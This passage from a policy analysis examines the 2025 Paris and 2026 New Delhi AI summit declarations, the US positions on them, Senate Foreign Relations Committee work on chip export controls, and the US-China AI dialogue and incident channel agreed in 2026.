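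This defense fits the United States less well. Vance's security concerns were the theft of American technology and the spread of Chinese equipment, and China would hardly have signed a declaration against either. His speech also did not call for the stronger commitments on dangerous models that the institute's supporters wanted.

A better American argument concerns foreign regulation. In the declaration, the signatories acknowledge the work of the EU and the Council of Europe on AI, take account of "international frameworks", and reaffirm what UN members had agreed the year before. Each text builds on earlier ones, so a government that dislikes the direction has some reason to stop signing early. The new administration also had little time to change the draft. Diplomats usually spend weeks on such a document, as Worldcrunch pointed out, and this was the first international one since Trump's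 return.

The signatories acknowledged the EU's work, but that did not mean adopting its law. In the same sentence they acknowledged the work of the G7 and the OECD, and the United States belongs to both. The EU could also enforce the Digital Services Act against American companies whether or not Vance signed the declaration. If the administration feared that others would misread its signature, it could have signed and published its reservations.

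Supporters of signing can argue that the declaration would have constrained the United States very little, since it had endorsed two earlier declarations without giving up any freedom to make its own policy. But a declaration that imposes no constraints may also have little value, and refusing to sign made the new administration's position much clearer to European governments than another signature would have.

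They can also argue that a country gains influence over the next text by staying inside the group. That was a reasonable argument in February 2025, when India was preparing to take over as host. Yet the refusal did not shut out the United States, which endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. It is harder to tell whether refusing to sign in Paris won it any concessions in New Delhi. The summit series looked less secure at the time, and some European officials told CSIS that they were thinking of asking for no more summits.

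China's signature is the most awkward fact for the administration. Vance warned other countries against partnership with authoritarian governments, and the same day China joined Japan, India and most of Europe in signing a declaration that the United States had refused to sign. Fick had valued shared norms as a basis for calling out violators, which is difficult for a country that hasn't signed the text in question. However, the Paris declaration contained almost nothing that a country could clearly break, so China improved its image while committing to very little, and the United States lost less than it would have by refusing to sign at Bletchley.

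## New Delhi 2026 and the committee's focus on China

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026 and opened it to 300,000 people. It was more of a trade show than a policy conference, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 endorsers of the declaration, which is dated February 19: 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund for farming in poor countries. The United States, China, Russia and Iran are all on the list. All ten founding members of the AI safety institute network endorsed the declaration, including the two that had refused to endorse the one in Paris.

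### How the declaration changed

| Subject | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A paragraph on "Trust and Safety" that praises Bletchley and Seoul | The word does not appear; a paragraph on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" |
| Inclusion | "Inclusive" AI as a priority, with gender equality and linguistic diversity | The word "inclusive" does not appear; cheaper and wider access to AI |
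| Sustainability | AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet" | The word "sustainable" does not appear; energy-efficient systems |
| Governance | Coordination in international governance, a UN dialogue and a scientific panel | The word does not appear; respect for national sovereignty |
| "Voluntary" | Once, about commitments from earlier summits | Ten times, mostly about the summit's own initiatives |

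The New Delhi signatories kept some of the ideas from Paris but not the terms used for them. They wanted all countries to be able to afford AI, which is a large part of what "inclusive" had meant in Paris. They acknowledged AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources, but presented efficiency partly as a way to make AI cheaper.

The language on safety and governance shrank much more. The signatories recognized the importance of security in AI systems and of "industry-led voluntary measures", but named no dangers. The Bletchley text had warned of catastrophic harm, and the Paris text had mentioned risks to information integrity. The Paris text, on the Prime Minister of Canada's website, also refers to human rights law and to the work of the UN, the EU and the Council of Europe. The New Delhi text does not mention human rights and refers only to "existing international and other initiatives".

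The New Delhi text also uses weaker verbs than the Paris one. In Paris, governments launched a platform and reaffirmed a commitment to a UN dialogue. In New Delhi they "take note of" six initiatives, which is close to the weakest acknowledgment a government can give. These include a charter on access to basic AI resources, a collection of successful uses of AI for other countries to copy, and a network of scientific institutions.

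### Why the United States signed

Kratsios, who led the American delegation, did not mention the declaration in his speech. The White House's account, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), also omits it. As with the refusal in Paris, explanations of the US decision come from other people.

Brookings pointed to the New Delhi text's voluntary and non-binding wording, and suggested that the administration might be open to soft cooperation while rejecting binding rules and new international bodies. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because the Paris declaration was not binding either. But the New Delhi text repeats in almost every paragraph that it is voluntary and non-binding, which makes it harder to cite later as a step toward regulation.

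The change in content explains more, because almost all of the language that had reportedly put the Americans off in Paris was gone. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, noted that the emphasis on industry-led measures also matched the administration's positions.

It is less clear that the United States obtained these changes. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that European officials received on February 10, already has all ten uses of "voluntary" and is almost identical to the final text, so the wording was not a last-minute concession in New Delhi. American diplomats may have asked for it earlier, or India may have written a text that every government, including those of the United States and Iran, could sign. India had some reason to avoid a repeat of Paris, where two governments refused to sign, so the US refusal there may have helped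 the United States without any bargaining.

Britain's signature suggests that the text alone may not explain why countries signed. Britain had found the Paris text lacking on global governance and security, yet it signed the New Delhi declaration, which contains nothing on global governance and only general language on security. Either its objections in Paris mattered less than it said, or it had other reasons to sign in New Delhi, such as its relations with India and the United States. The United States had commercial reasons to sign.

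### Kratsios's speech and the American offers

Kratsios brought a more senior group than the White House advisers who had been expected to attend the Paris summit. It included Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, Under Secretary of Commerce William Kimmitt, and Ambassador to India Sergio Gor. The Foreign Relations Committee examines nominees for the posts Helberg and Gor hold, so it could readily question both about the New Delhi summit.

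In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that governance had to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people, and that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control". He accused the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Paris signatories had supported, of maintaining an atmosphere of fear. He approved of the summits' move from "safety" to "action" to "impact", but doubted that the new names reflected much real change.

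Like Vance in Paris, Kratsios claimed that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies. He added that it shuts developing countries out of the AI economy, and compared AI to nuclear power, which he thought the world had abandoned out of fear. He gave no example of a global body that had held back AI in this way. But he also said that people would not trust AI without policies to protect them, and that the administration wanted Congress to write a national framework covering areas including children, workers and intellectual property.

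Kratsios advised other governments against international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". A critic could fairly call the declaration his own government endorsed "purely symbolic". Opposing "global governance" is consistent with endorsing the declaration if the term means institutions with some authority over states, rather than any joint text. But by that definition, the Paris declaration was not global governance either, except perhaps in its support for the UN dialogue and panel.

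Most of the speech was a sales pitch. Kratsios told governments that "real AI sovereignty" meant owning and using the best technology available, and that no country could realistically build everything itself. They should therefore buy parts of the American "stack", meaning the chips, data centers, models and applications that make up an AI system, and develop their own companies alongside it. He announced several programs to help:

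- The Commerce Department would include partner countries' leading AI companies in American export packages.
- A Tech Prosperity Corps within the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers to countries that import American AI.
- The Export-Import Bank, the International Development Finance Corporation, the Millennium Challenge Corporation and a new World Bank fund, among others, would help developing countries pay.
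- The Commerce Department's CAISI would work with industry on standards for AI agents.

Kratsios said of American-built infrastructure, "They build it; it's yours", but a country that runs on American chips still depends on American export policy for the next ones. He himself noted that the Biden administration had put India in a supposed second tier for chip exports and that Trump had repealed the rule. A policy that changes so much between presidents gives countries a reason to have other suppliers. Brookings, in a report with the Centre for European Policy Studies, agreed with Kratsios that full self-sufficiency was out of reach for most countries, but it recommended diversifying suppliers and partners.

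India also joined Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain agreement (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). So the administration was willing to organize other countries around AI when it led the group, and Fick's "variable geometry" continued after the Biden administration.

The offers mattered more to the Foreign Relations Committee than the declaration did. The committee oversees the Peace Corps, the Millennium Challenge Corporation and the Development Finance Corporation, so it can examine their spending on AI exports more directly than a government's decision to "take note of" a charter.

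Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. It is unclear whether the United States will send a delegation or what it would want from a declaration. The New Delhi text suggests what the United States could accept. A Swiss draft that brought back the UN dialogue would probably meet the same objections as the Paris draft.

### The committee's work on chips and exports

While India prepared its summit, members of the committee were mainly concerned with competition from China. In November 2025 Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced a resolution on American "primacy in artificial intelligence" and keeping the most advanced chips from China. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, cosponsored it, according to Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025).

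Coons was also the senior Democrat on the committee's subcommittee for East Asia, the Pacific and international cybersecurity, which Ricketts chaired. The subcommittee held a hearing on December 2, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) names four witnesses:

- Gregory Allen, of CSIS's AI center
- Tarun Chhabra, head of national security policy at the AI company Anthropic and a fellow at the Hoover Institution
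- Chris Miller, a professor at Tufts University
- James Mulvenon, of the consultancy Pamir

In opening remarks published by his office, Coons argued that China had the advantage in energy and talent but was struggling to make advanced chips. Lutnick had testified that spring that China could produce only 200,000 a year, and Coons said American and allied companies made more than 10 million. He called this lead "our sole competitive critical advantage in AI" and concluded that the United States should export its full AI stack to allies and partners and deny adversaries the means to build their own. He and Ricketts were introducing the SAFE Chips Act, which was meant to protect the American lead in computing power.

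The figures compare the number of chips and not their quality, so the real gap in computing power may have been different. They still explain why senators from both parties cared so much about export controls. If a shortage of chips is China's only serious weakness, the United States has little reason to sell it more. But the American lead would then depend on export controls alone.

Coons did not mention the AI summits, although the next one was less than three months away. The opening remarks presented allies as customers for American technology and partners in keeping it from China. At the 2023 hearing, by contrast, senators had spent much of their time on international norms.

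Risch and Ricketts pursued the same aim with Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, in a bill on chipmaking equipment. It would require the Commerce and State Departments to persuade allied suppliers to restrict sales of this equipment to chipmakers in adversarial countries. If the allies refused, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies' equipment. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, a Dutch equipment maker, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

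The objection is understandable, since the bill offers allies cooperation but penalizes them if they decline. The bill's supporters can answer that controls do little if China can buy an equivalent machine from the Netherlands. A separate bill from Cotton would require advanced chips to carry location tracking. Industry groups opposed both bills and said tracking would make foreign customers trust American products less, which would also hurt the export program Kratsios had promoted in New Delhi. Anthropic, Chhabra's employer, was an exception to the industry's lobbying.

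The Senate Banking Committee has primary jurisdiction over export controls, so even on chips the Foreign Relations Committee could not simply approve a bill and send it to the floor. Republicans agreed to put both measures into a large amendment to the annual defense bill, the route Congress had used in 2022 for the reporting rules on non-binding instruments. As of September, the defense bill was stalled until after the November elections.

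The committee had more direct control over the U.S. Tech PATH Act, which Ricketts and Shaheen sponsored. The committee's *Read Out* lists the bill as one of 24 it approved on June 17, 2026. The act would help partner countries buy American cyber and digital technology and rely less on China's, according to the committee's *Ranking Member Shaheen Secures Key Foreign Policy Wins in Committee Business Meeting*. Risch and Shaheen praised it together. On exports, then, the committee's leaders and the administration wanted much the same thing, and the parties disagreed over how to deal with China itself.

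### Appeals for an agreement with China

Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, and they agreed to start talks on AI. Afterward, the committee's ten Democrats issued a joint statement saying that dialogue with China was important to maintain, but that Trump had failed to use the meeting to advance any objective important to Americans. No Republican on the committee signed it. Traders Union covered the statement under the headline *Senate Foreign Relations Democrats criticize Trump-Xi summit over Taiwan, trade and AI*.

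The talks would be the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On September 23, before Xi came to Washington, seventeen Democratic senators urged Trump to go beyond talks and seek a formal agreement with China on how companies develop, test and use the most advanced models. Van Hollen led the letter and Duckworth signed it, so at least two committee members supported it. Other signers included Cantwell and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrats on the Commerce and Banking Committees.

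The senators wanted the two governments to discuss testing standards, oversight of models and human control of autonomous systems, including weapons. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). They wanted "technological verification of any agreed upon terms", according to the letter quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

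Verification was the most important of these requests, and it addressed the doubts about China that Risch and Menendez had raised at the 2023 hearing. The senators cited US arms agreements with the Soviet Union that included ways to verify compliance. Those agreements show that rivals can make such deals, but not how to make one for AI. Inspectors can count missiles, but a government could train or copy a model in a building that looks like any other data center. The senators called for technical work on this problem.

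A formal agreement would also have given the committee much more to do than any summit declaration had, especially if Trump had submitted it as a treaty.

The idea had some Republican support in the House. On September 24, the bipartisan Problem Solvers Caucus (2026) asked Trump for closer coordination with China on testing and reporting AI incidents, and for clear consequences for AI-enabled cyberattacks on American infrastructure. House Democrats had sent their own appeal six days earlier (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026).

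Many of the same politicians wanted tighter chip controls. On the day of the letter, Warren appeared with Schumer and Kim to demand votes on the export bills, and said that Congress should set this policy by law instead of leaving it to talks with China. The two aims are compatible, but China might ask for chips in return for agreeing to rules, and the legislation Warren wanted would have prevented that trade.

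### What the Washington meeting produced

The United States and China agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Xinhua, China's state news agency, confirmed the dialogue and the channel in *Urgent* (2026) but continued to call the technology artificial intelligence.

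The senators had asked Trump to raise AI directly with Xi, and the two leaders endorsed a process but announced no testing standards, means of verification or pause. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the meeting, although analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. The channel is still more concrete than anything in the New Delhi declaration, which both countries had endorsed seven months earlier, because someone has to decide whether to use it when a model causes damage across a border.

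Senators on the committee reacted to the Trump-Xi summit along party lines. Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, praised the two leaders for working constructively, but warned that China was ahead in adopting AI even though the United States had more capable models. Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, used the summit to criticize Republicans for blocking a resolution against China's intimidation of its critics abroad, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026).

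Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, not the State Department, worked on the incident channel in the talks before Xi's arrival. The Foreign Relations Committee does not oversee the Treasury, but the Case-Zablocki Act applies to every department. If the arrangements were a qualifying non-binding instrument, the State Department had to report them by the end of October. The governments planned the next round of the dialogue for November, but it is unclear whether it took place.
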